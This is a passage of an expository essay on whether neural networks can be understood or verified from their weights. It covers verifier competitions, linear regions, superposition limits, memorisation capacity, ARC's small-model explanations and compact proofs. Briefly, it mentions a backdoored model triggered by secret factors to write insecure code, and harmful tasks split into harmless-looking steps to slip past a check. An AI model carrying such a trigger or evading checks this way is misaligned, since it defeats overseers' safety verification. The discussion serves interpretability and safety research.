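A language model that follows instructions is in a similar position. A capable model can often apply a new code or the rules of an invented card game when a prompt defines them. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can carry out long procedures, because it reads its own earlier text and applies the same weights again for each new token. Its mechanisms might include one for finding the next instruction and another for keeping track of intermediate results. An inspector could describe both correctly and still not know what the model would do with a particular page of instructions.

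Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program run on a computer with unlimited memory, whether it will ever stop. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so this theorem doesn't strictly apply, and in principle someone could list all its possible runs. In practice there are far too many, and for many procedures nobody knows a faster way to find the result than to carry out the steps.

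Someone who understands an interpreter can still prove guarantees that hold for every program it runs. The lookup network can only output entries from its table, so if the table contains only zeros, the output is always 0. The seL4 proof is a larger example. For a language model, a comparable guarantee might be that some check for harmful aims applies to every step of every procedure. The inspector would also have to show that a harmful task can't pass the check by being split into harmless-looking steps.

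### What verifiers can prove

NP-completeness makes it very unlikely that any method is fast for every network, but the networks people train might be easier than logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case but found that it often did reasonably well in practice. They tried it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For example, they proved that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs, so it had far fewer cases to check.

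Verifiers usually work out the range of outputs that a whole set of inputs can produce. The nine-parameter network, y = ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when a and b are each between 0 and 1. The sum a + b is then between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1. These ranges don't prove the claim, because if the first unit could output 2 while the second output 0, y would be 2. That combination is impossible because both units depend on the same sum, but the separate ranges don't capture this dependence.

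The next step is to split the problem at the second unit:

- If a + b is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = a + b, which is at most 1.
- If a + b is more than 1, then y = (a + b) − 2(a + b − 1) = 2 − (a + b), which is less than 1.

Two cases are enough to prove the claim for infinitely many inputs. The calculation goes through the layers in order, as running the network does, but it handles a whole range of inputs at once. The best verifiers use linear bounds that track how units depend on shared inputs, and they split into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

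Developers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a main track with 3,373 questions about networks of between roughly 100 and 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had the AI tool Claude Code write it over two months.

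The results varied widely between sets of questions:

| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Image classification (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
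| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The aircraft networks are the ones from 2017. Some of the original questions took days to answer, and a few runs never finished, but three tools now answer all 186 within about two minutes each. The table suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the image generators are much larger than the classifiers, but the questions about the generators vary only five inputs. The CIFAR-100 questions are also harder than average, because the people who set them removed those that a simple method could prove.

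The competition includes logic puzzles turned into ReLU networks, with up to 100 unknowns. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three of the seven tools correctly solved all 100 puzzles. Nobody could try all 2^100 settings of the unknowns in the largest puzzles, so the tools must rule out huge numbers of settings at once. However, random puzzles of this size are easy for modern puzzle solvers, and the theorem still applies to harder ones.

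Most of the image questions concern small changes to a single image, such as whether any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value can alter the label. An image in CIFAR-10, a common set of small pictures, has 3,072 colour values. Even if these are whole numbers from 0 to 255, a proof covers about 5^3,072 images, or 10^2,147. That is far more than anyone could test, but only about one part in 10^5,251 of all possible images of that size. A verifier extends coverage from single images to small regions around them, but gives no assurance about an image that is far from all of those regions.

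Some questions cover every state a system could be in. One set of 12 is about whether control systems with two to six variables meet a safety condition for all values of those variables within given limits. Three tools answered all 12 questions, but the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

Training can make networks easier to verify, much as the seL4 team designed their kernel to be easier to prove correct, but this has drawbacks. One network listed by Ladner and colleagues, trained to resist input changes of up to 2/255, labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under all such changes for 66.0%. Across six networks trained in this way, 5% of 60,000 questions were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

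The sentence classifiers are the closest thing in the table to a chatbot. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a tiny network then classifies. Each question is whether the tiny network gives the right answer everywhere in a box drawn around several paraphrases of a sentence. The best tools proved that it does for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. The counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

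Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. A large language model with 10^12 parameters is about 7,000 times the size of the largest network in the competition.

A verifier can prove a property of a network without explaining how the network works, but it can also check an existing explanation. Hadad and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN to search a region for any input on which the outputs of a network and a proposed circuit differ by more than a set amount. On image models, this produced circuits that provably match the network throughout such regions, whereas circuits chosen by sampling stopped matching after tiny changes to the input. Circuit discovery is hard because a circuit that matches the network on one input may not match it on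 others, and this method addresses that problem only within limited regions.

### Are trained networks easier, and is an estimate enough?

The competition results give some support to the view that trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic about finding circuits. They accept that training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easy, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. Both views could be right, since proving a property over a small region of inputs is a different task from finding the smallest circuit that matches a network on every input.

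Some of these problems are much easier to solve approximately. Marzari and colleagues replaced exact counting with a method that repeatedly cuts down the input region, counts the unsafe inputs in a small remaining piece and scales up the result. This gives a bound on the share of unsafe inputs that holds with a known probability, and they could use it on the aircraft networks. Their method for safe regions gives a cautious estimate of how much of the input space is safe. Other researchers try to turn explanations of very small networks into compact proofs about accuracy, or to estimate average behaviour directly from the weights.

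Whether an estimate of the failure rate is good enough depends on what might cause the failure. If failures are accidental, a low enough rate may be sufficient. But for the model that writes insecure code when it sees the factors of N, an accurate estimate on ordinary prompts would be almost exactly zero, even though whoever chose the factors could trigger the failure at any time.

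## How many mechanisms can a fixed number of parameters hold?

Olah's argument helps only if there are far fewer mechanisms than inputs. One objection is that the number of mechanisms also grows combinatorially. The 300 ReLU units of an aircraft network have 2^300 on-off combinations, and each can give a different linear function. Ten million features can form about 5 × 10^13 pairs. If every such combination is a mechanism, an inspector can't check all the mechanisms either.

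The strength of this objection depends on what counts as a mechanism, because the parameter count limits the number of mechanisms under some definitions but has little effect on it under others.

### Linear regions

A list of a ReLU network's linear regions, with the linear function for each, would describe the network completely. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that a network with N units has at most 2^N regions. How close it comes to that limit depends on its architecture.

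In a network with one layer and one input, each unit switches on or off at a single point, so 300 units give at most 301 regions. With two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line, so 300 units divide the plane into at most 1 + 300 + 44,850 = 45,151 regions.

Extra layers can raise the count enormously by folding the input. The nine-parameter network showed how: as the sum of its inputs increased, its output climbed to 1 and then came back down. A rescaled version with one input is

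T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. This is like folding a strip of paper in half. x and 1 − x land in the same place, so later layers treat them identically. With a second copy of T applied to the result, the output rises and falls twice, in four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. With 150 copies, the network has 300 units and 901 parameters. In exact arithmetic, it has 2^150 linear regions between 0 and 1, or about 1.4 × 10^45.

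Montúfar and colleagues extend the trick to n₀ inputs and L layers of n units each. They divide each layer's units into n₀ groups and use each group to fold one input ⌊n/n₀⌋ times, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The last layer then cuts up the folded space. This gives at least

⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)]

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n. For two inputs and ten layers of 30 units, this comes to about 7 × 10^23. The same 300 units in a single layer could manage only 45,151.

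However, the folding network has one mechanism repeated 150 times, not 10^45 mechanisms. Anyone who understands that mechanism can predict the network's output for any input x between 0 and 1 by multiplying x by 2^149, dropping the whole-number part and applying T once.

Training doesn't usually produce networks like this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved a limit on the average number of regions in networks with random weights and biases. For N neurons and n₀ inputs, with N at least as large as n₀, the average number per unit of input volume is at most

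(TN)^n₀ / n₀!

where T is now a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. The folding network gets around the limit because its slope doubles with every layer and reaches 2^150 by the end, which random weights are very unlikely to produce.

They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the space of images. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for a network of 60 neurons, and changed little over 20 passes through the training data. It also stayed close to its starting value in networks trained to memorise random data.

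However, the exponent in the formula is the number of inputs, and the digit images have 784 pixels. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the limit is 2^N. A single layer of 60 random units with 784 inputs has 2^60 regions, about 10^18, because 60 boundaries in that many dimensions can cross in every possible combination. The low counts apply to a slice of the input space and are little guide to the number of regions in the whole space.

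*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks, in which many regions had similar linear functions, as evidence that a raw count of regions may overestimate how nonlinear a network is. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they have no exact linear regions to count.

All 10^18 regions of the 60-unit layer come from 60 boundaries, and an inspector could examine each boundary separately. The logic puzzles showed that it can be very hard to work out which combinations of units can occur. But that difficulty comes from how the parts act together, and it doesn't mean that the network has more parts than parameters.

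### Storing features and computing them

Superposition raises a more serious version of the objection, because features are much closer to what people mean by mechanisms. How serious it is depends partly on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer of n neurons.

To estimate the number, take M directions and set each of their n coordinates at random to +1/√n or −1/√n. The overlap between two directions (their dot product) is then the average of n random signs, which is usually close to zero. By a standard inequality, the chance that it is further from zero than ε is at most 2e^(−ε²n/2). There are about M²/2 pairs, so the expected number that overlap too much is less than M²e^(−ε²n/2). If this is below 1, at least one choice of directions has no such pairs. The layer therefore has room for about

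M = e^(ε²n/4)

directions. With 10,000 neurons and a permitted overlap of 0.1, that is e^25, or about 70 billion, with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the number of neurons squares the number of directions.

A later layer can read these features only if few of them are active at once. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, 100 active features typically add an error of about √(100/10,000) = 0.1 to the reading of another feature, whose own signal is 1. With 10,000 active, the error would be as large as the signal. Shi and colleagues give an example of a small arrangement that fails completely. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, cancel when all three features are equally active, so "all on" looks the same as "all off".

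A network with room for 70 billion directions may not be able to use them, because it also needs weights to compute when each feature should be active. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, calculated how many weights this takes for very simple features, each of which is the "and" of two input features.

Suppose a network has a million input features and a million outputs, and each output is the "and" of one pair of features. There are about 5 × 10^11 possible pairs, so it takes about 39 bits to specify one output's pair and about 39 million bits to specify the pairs for all million outputs. If one network design must be able to compute any such list of pairs, different lists need different parameter settings, so the parameters must contain at least that many bits.

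In general, computing m outputs requires a number of bits at least proportional to m log m. This holds even if the network may be wrong on a fixed share, below half, of a chosen set of test inputs. If the weights form n-by-n grids and the number of layers and bits per weight are fixed, the number of neurons, n, must grow at least as fast as √(m log m), so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n such features. For 10,000 neurons, that is roughly ten million features, ignoring constant factors, compared with 70 billion directions.

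Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, with a number of neurons proportional to √m log m. In its simplest form, each output has its own random set of neurons, all of which receive both of that output's input features. Each neuron computes the "and" of the two as ReLU(a + b − 1), like the gates in the multiplier. The sets overlap, which causes interference, but averaging over each set weakens it and a threshold removes the rest. The basic design assumes that at most two input features are active at once. Allowing v of them multiplies the network's size by a factor that grows as v × 2^v × log m, which exceeds 20 million for v = 20.

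A different construction appears to beat the limit. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how one layer can compute the "and" of every pair of its input features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a pair estimates the "and" of that pair. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many features are active, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, where m is now the number of input features. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √m.

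These results concern very large networks. The proof uses the eighth power of log m, which Shi and colleagues calculate to be about 2.5 × 10^10 for a million features. Using one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10^11 neurons, so the saving at that size is modest at best, and requiring a small error could eliminate it.

The two results don't conflict. Computing the "and" of every pair is a single task that takes one sentence to state, whereas the lower limit applies to a design that can compute any chosen list of pairs. Reading the all-pairs outputs also requires knowing which neurons to average for each pair, and a readout that does this needs weights too. In *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the layer width needed to read every pair grows only as k log m, where m is the number of features and k, the number active, is much smaller. But each pair has its own readout unit,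 so a million features would need half a trillion units.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes the "and" of every pair readable. Such a layer has learned nothing, so crediting it with half a trillion mechanisms makes little sense. A feature that an observer can read is part of the network's computation only if later weights use it, and those weights count toward the parameter total.

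There is some evidence that small networks learn to share neurons in this way. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks trained to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. With the usual squared-error penalty, the network learned only half the features. With a fourth-power penalty, which weights large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. The network still computed only twice as many features as it had neurons, which is far fewer than exponentially many.

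It is uncertain how far these limits apply to real language models, because the mathematical results assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know whether a significant share of real features are sparse in this sense.

### Bits

A network with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(bP) possible settings, so its parameters can hold at most bP bits of information, regardless of what features are.

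Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of this capacity training uses. They trained small language models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, contains 704 bits. If a trained model gives that string a probability of 2^−100, a compression program with access to the model needs only 100 bits to record it, so the model must hold the other 604.

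The researchers added this up over each dataset and used larger datasets until the total stopped rising. For models of 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, the total levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only about 9%.

Other measurements vary with the kind of content and the training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even after compressing the weights to eight bits each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model could memorise from Wikidata, a public database, grew in proportion to its size. These results depend on the training methods used, so better methods might store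 more, but never more than b bits per parameter.

If the rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for much larger models, a trillion parameters would store 3.6 × 10^12 bits. If each mechanism takes 39 bits, like the "and" features above, training could independently specify at most about 90 billion of them. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 770,000 years to check them all.

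The same limit barely restricts how many behaviours those mechanisms can produce. A table of the sums of all pairs of 64-bit numbers would take about 2 × 10^40 bits, but the adder produces them all from an eight-row table and the instruction to apply it 64 times. A network that learns a rule has to store only the rule, not its results. If the network also acts as an interpreter, the input supplies programs that the weights don't contain.

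Training on real text pushes models towards rules of this kind. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised specific passages until their capacity was full, then memorised them less and began to learn more general patterns. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. To do well on the rest, it has to rely on patterns that apply to many passages.

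But the limit in bits applies to the shortest description of what the network has learned, and a description that people can follow might be much longer.

### Pairs and triples

Explaining each feature separately might not be enough, because features can combine in unexpected ways. PHP's critical flaws came from interactions between parts that people already understood. Suppose a model has ten million features, slightly fewer than the twelve million that Adler and Shavit say researchers identified in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The table shows how long it would take to inspect every feature, every pair and every triple, at one minute each for a person or one second each for a machine.

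| What to inspect | How many | One person | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 10^7 | 83 working years | 17 minutes |
| Pairs | 5 × 10^13 | 400 million working years | 160 years |
| Triples | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^15 working years | 500 million years |

Automated labelling would make single features easy to label, and a million machines could label all the pairs in under two years. But there are about 3.3 million times as many triples as pairs, so each additional feature in a combination would require another speed-up of about that size.

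Faster labelling also doesn't guarantee useful labels. Researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They may score each feature by how well a description in words predicts when it is active. Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature that scores well. They cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

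A better way to reduce the work is to skip the pairs that don't interact. The limit in bits suggests that a shortcut like this exists. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold less than a third of the bits needed to record an arbitrary yes or no for each of the 5 × 10^13 pairs, so the model can't have learned a separate rule for every pair. Either most pairs don't interact in any way that matters, or their interactions follow from something simpler, such as the directions of the features.

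Adler and Shavit suggest that each input feature usually affects few outputs. In the case they treat as typical, a feature affects at most the fourth root of the number of outputs, or 56 out of ten million. They don't report measurements from large models.

A computer can look for the strong interactions before anyone interprets them. The direct effect of one feature on another through a grid of weights depends only on the weights and the two directions. For ten million features in a layer of 10,000 neurons, calculating all of these effects takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, or roughly half an hour on a chip that performs 10^15 a second. If each feature had 100 strong partners, 500 million pairs would be left to interpret. Interpreting them would take one person about 4,200 working years, or the 10,000 machines about 14 hours.

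The weak interactions are harder to dismiss because they can add up. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01, which is negligible for a single pair. When 100 features are active, their overlaps with another feature usually partly cancel and add up to about 0.1. But if all 100 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to 1, and the other feature would appear to be fully on when it was off. Random testing would almost never find such a combination, but someone searching for harmful prompts might. An explanation based only on strong interactions could therefore work well on ordinary inputs and fail on deliberately chosen ones.

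An inspector could instead consider only the combinations that occur. If 100 features are active at a given token, they form just 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. But other tokens activate other features, and the inspector would have to reason about inputs again to work out which combinations untested prompts could produce.

### What the parameter count limits

A network's parameter count limits how many things training can specify separately, including neurons, memorised facts and features computed by independently chosen rules. A large model could still have billions of these, but a longer prompt doesn't add any.

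Linear regions, readable properties, combinations of features and behaviours can all far outnumber the parameters, because they follow from how a smaller number of parts interact. The objection is right that nobody could list them. The adder and the folding network can be checked without a list, because a short argument from their parts covers every case. For a hard logic puzzle built from ReLUs, nobody knows an argument much shorter than a search. A trained network could be like either, or a mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from its parameter count.

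## Have very small networks been fully understood?

One way to study trained networks is to try to fully explain some whose weights would fit on a page. If a finite list of weights were enough to understand a network, these should be easy to explain.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each of which learned a simple task on a list of numbers. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but could not fully explain it.

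Both of these models, and a smaller one with ten parameters, find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update their neurons after each, using the same weights every time. After the last number, another set of weights turns the neurons' values into a score for each position, and the model's answer is the position with the highest score.

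### Ten parameters

The ten-parameter model reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has two neurons, p and q, which both start at 0. ARC also built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1, and this version is easier to follow. For each number x, it updates both neurons at once:

p ← ReLU(x − p + q)
q ← ReLU(p − q − x)

After the first number, p − q = x₀, because p holds x₀ when x₀ is positive and q holds −x₀ when x₀ is negative. After the second number, p = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and q = ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The first position's score is p − q, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second position's score is q − p, which equals x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

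The trained model's weights have the same signs but less tidy values. Let D be the second position's score minus the first's, so that D should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The ReLUs divide the plane of possible inputs into six linear regions, three with x₀ positive and three with x₀ negative. In each region,

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ from region to region.

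In four of the regions, only one neuron is on at the end, and D has the right sign throughout. In the other two, both neurons are on. These regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, but the model's answer changes where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, so the model makes mistakes in the wedge between the two lines. The wedge is thin because a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048 in both regions.

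The researchers wanted to explain the model's accuracy on pairs of numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. Every direction from the origin is equally likely for these pairs, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle. Two lines near 45 degrees whose slopes differ by one part in 2,048 are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart, so the two wedges together take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π. The predicted error rate is one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring the error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, but this calculation takes a handful of operations.

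### Counting surprise in bits

The prediction is accurate, but that alone doesn't show that the explanation is complete. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to measure completeness:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that had to be checked for the explanation and could have turned out otherwise. A yes-or-no fact with even odds adds one bit. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who has the explanation. An outcome with probability P adds log₂(1/P) bits.

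ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". There are 256 possible inputs, so without an explanation the behaviour is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads, which is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an "or", which outputs "true" in three cases out of four, adds one bit of explanation and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, and "A or not A" is always true. Confirming this takes 22 more yes-or-no checks of matching parts, which brings the total to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

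ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the explanation's total surprise with the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the model. Picking one design out of 1,024, for example, is ten bits of optimisation. An explanation amounts to full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation.

For the ten-parameter model, the count is as follows:

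| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ match to one part in 2^11 in each of the two middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The four comparisons in the second row follow from the size checks in the first, so 36 bits would be enough. Either way, almost no surprise remains, because the calculation predicts the error rate so closely.

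The number of bits of optimisation that training applied is harder to estimate, so the test depends partly on a judgement about training. The upper limit is 320 bits if each weight takes 32. ARC considers 40 bits plausible, since training probably had to tune the two middle regions to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. ARC is "relatively comfortable" saying that the network is fully understood.

Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, provided no other explanation has a lower total. Stephen Casper made a similar allowance in an earlier contest, which asked people to recover the secret rule he had used to label a small transformer's training data. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* recounts that he marked the problem "solved", with an asterisk, after two researchers made a strong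 case that recovering the rule from the network was not tractable.

### Why checking each region stops working

The explanation of the ten-parameter model goes through its linear regions almost one by one. That works for six regions, but each extra number in the list acts like another layer, and layers can multiply regions quickly, as in the folding network. The 432-parameter model updates its 16 neurons ten times, so its ReLUs have 2^160 on-off combinations, though probably only a tiny fraction ever occur. But at 32 bits each, the weights hold only 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used one bit per region would be longer than the weights if it covered more than 13,824 regions.

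Such an explanation could be correct about every input and still fail the test, because it would be longer than the list of weights it was supposed to explain. It would also take far more computation than running the model on a sample of inputs.

The 32-parameter model has four neurons, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the work of analyzing it by using approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar cases together. The resulting estimates of the model's accuracy are about as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand the model, though they are less sure than they are about the smaller one. They learned enough to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

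### The 432-parameter model

The largest of the three models reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Since there were too many regions to check, ARC looked for neurons with an identifiable job. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others, and after rescaling they behave approximately like this:

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Suppose the list begins 3, 1, 5. After the first number, n₂ = 0 and n₄ = 3. After the second, n₂ = 3 and n₄ = 0, and after the third, n₂ = 3 and n₄ = 2. The sum n₂ + n₄ is 3, then 3, then 5, and at each step it equals the largest number so far. By induction, this holds for a list of any length (with 0 as the maximum if every number is negative).

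Three more neurons build on these two. If x is the number the model has just read, the five neurons hold approximately the following:

| Neuron | Value |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before x |
| 4 | How far x exceeds that number, or 0 if it doesn't |
| 7 | How far x falls short of the largest number so far |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number just before x |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number two places before x |

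Neurons 6 and 1 each use a maximum that leaves out one number. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC extended this idea by hand-building a 22-neuron model that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time.

The hand-built model shows one good way to do the task, but not how the trained model does it. With 22 neurons, the same design has 726 parameters. The researchers could not match most of the trained model's neurons to neurons in their own version. Most of the 11 neurons they did not decode have dense connections to the others. Even the five descriptions in the table are approximations. Their errors become more significant for more complex neurons, and the researchers have not worked out how these errors affect the answer.

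As a result, nobody can use this partial explanation to calculate that the model should be right 95.3% of the time. ARC has issued an open challenge to find a method that deduces the accuracy from the weights and is as precise as random sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough, even though *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports beating sampling on wide networks with random, untrained weights.

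Two readers have posted partial solutions in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a simple formula for what four of the neurons pass on to the next step. It combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation, but the reader got it by fitting recorded activations and could only partly explain how the weights produce it. The reader had not yet examined the other ten or so neurons.

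The other reader, Keane, found that the model is right 100% of the time if every number except the two largest is set to zero. The smaller numbers must therefore cause the errors on ordinary lists. Someone replied asking him to turn his account into an estimate of the model's accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He then took the pattern of active ReLUs at each step as known and combined the steps into a single linear function for each pair of positions. These functions come from the weights, but they describe lists with only two nonzero numbers, on which the model makes no mistakes, so they don't predict its error rate on ordinary lists. Neither reader produced the accuracy estimate that the challenge requires.

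ARC's longer-term plan is for computers to search for explanations, much as training searches for weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director, Paul Christiano, calls this a bet that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it in the first place, and he puts the odds at less than 50-50.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

An earlier project set a different standard, proving a minimum accuracy. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention layer and 8,320 parameters. There are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so the team could run a model on all of them. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

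Attention determines how much each number in the list contributes to the output. These models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The models then copy whatever they attend to.

Running a model on every list is already a proof of its accuracy, but a very long one. The team's idea was that someone who understands the mechanism should be able to write a shorter proof. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and compared that with the accuracy it guarantees. The table shows some of their 102 strategies:

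| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through every set of three numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the model with simpler approximations | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Also bound the errors of those approximations more cheaply | 2^21 | 28.3% |

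The second proof works because of how attention combines numbers. If the model is right on all the simpler lists made from a list's largest number, its last number and any one of the others, it must also be right on the original list. The proof therefore has to check at most about 262,000 sets of three numbers, and it can reuse many calculations between them. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every list, and the guarantee falls by less than five percentage points.

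The advantage is much greater for longer lists. For 20 numbers, there are 64^20 possible lists, or about 10^36, and running the model on all of them would take about 2^70 times as much computing as training the language model GPT-3. The same kind of proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. This is a small example of what Olah hoped for, because people used a network's structure to establish something about far more inputs than anyone could test.

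The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. For example, one grid of numbers determines how much attention each input number receives. Its main pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the grid with that pattern causes only a small error. But the grid is a product of several smaller grids of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

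The leftover errors looked like noise, and in the real model they mostly didn't build up. The team knew of no argument for why that was shorter than multiplying out the full grids, and they suspect that for many networks none exists. They also found that, among proofs of similar length, models that fitted the explanation more closely got better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general test of how accurate and simple an explanation is.

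ARC, which supported the project, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to cover every way that parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied. ARC prefers to assume that leftover errors are unrelated, and to revise the estimate if someone finds a pattern in them. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applied this approach to the same kind of model. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but they carry no guarantee.

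### Modular addition and a small language model

The models that find the largest number have no ordinary layers of neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks with 512 ReLU neurons that add two numbers modulo 59, where counting starts again from 0 after 58, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Researchers had already studied such networks closely and knew what went into and came out of the neurons, but not how the neurons turned one into the other.

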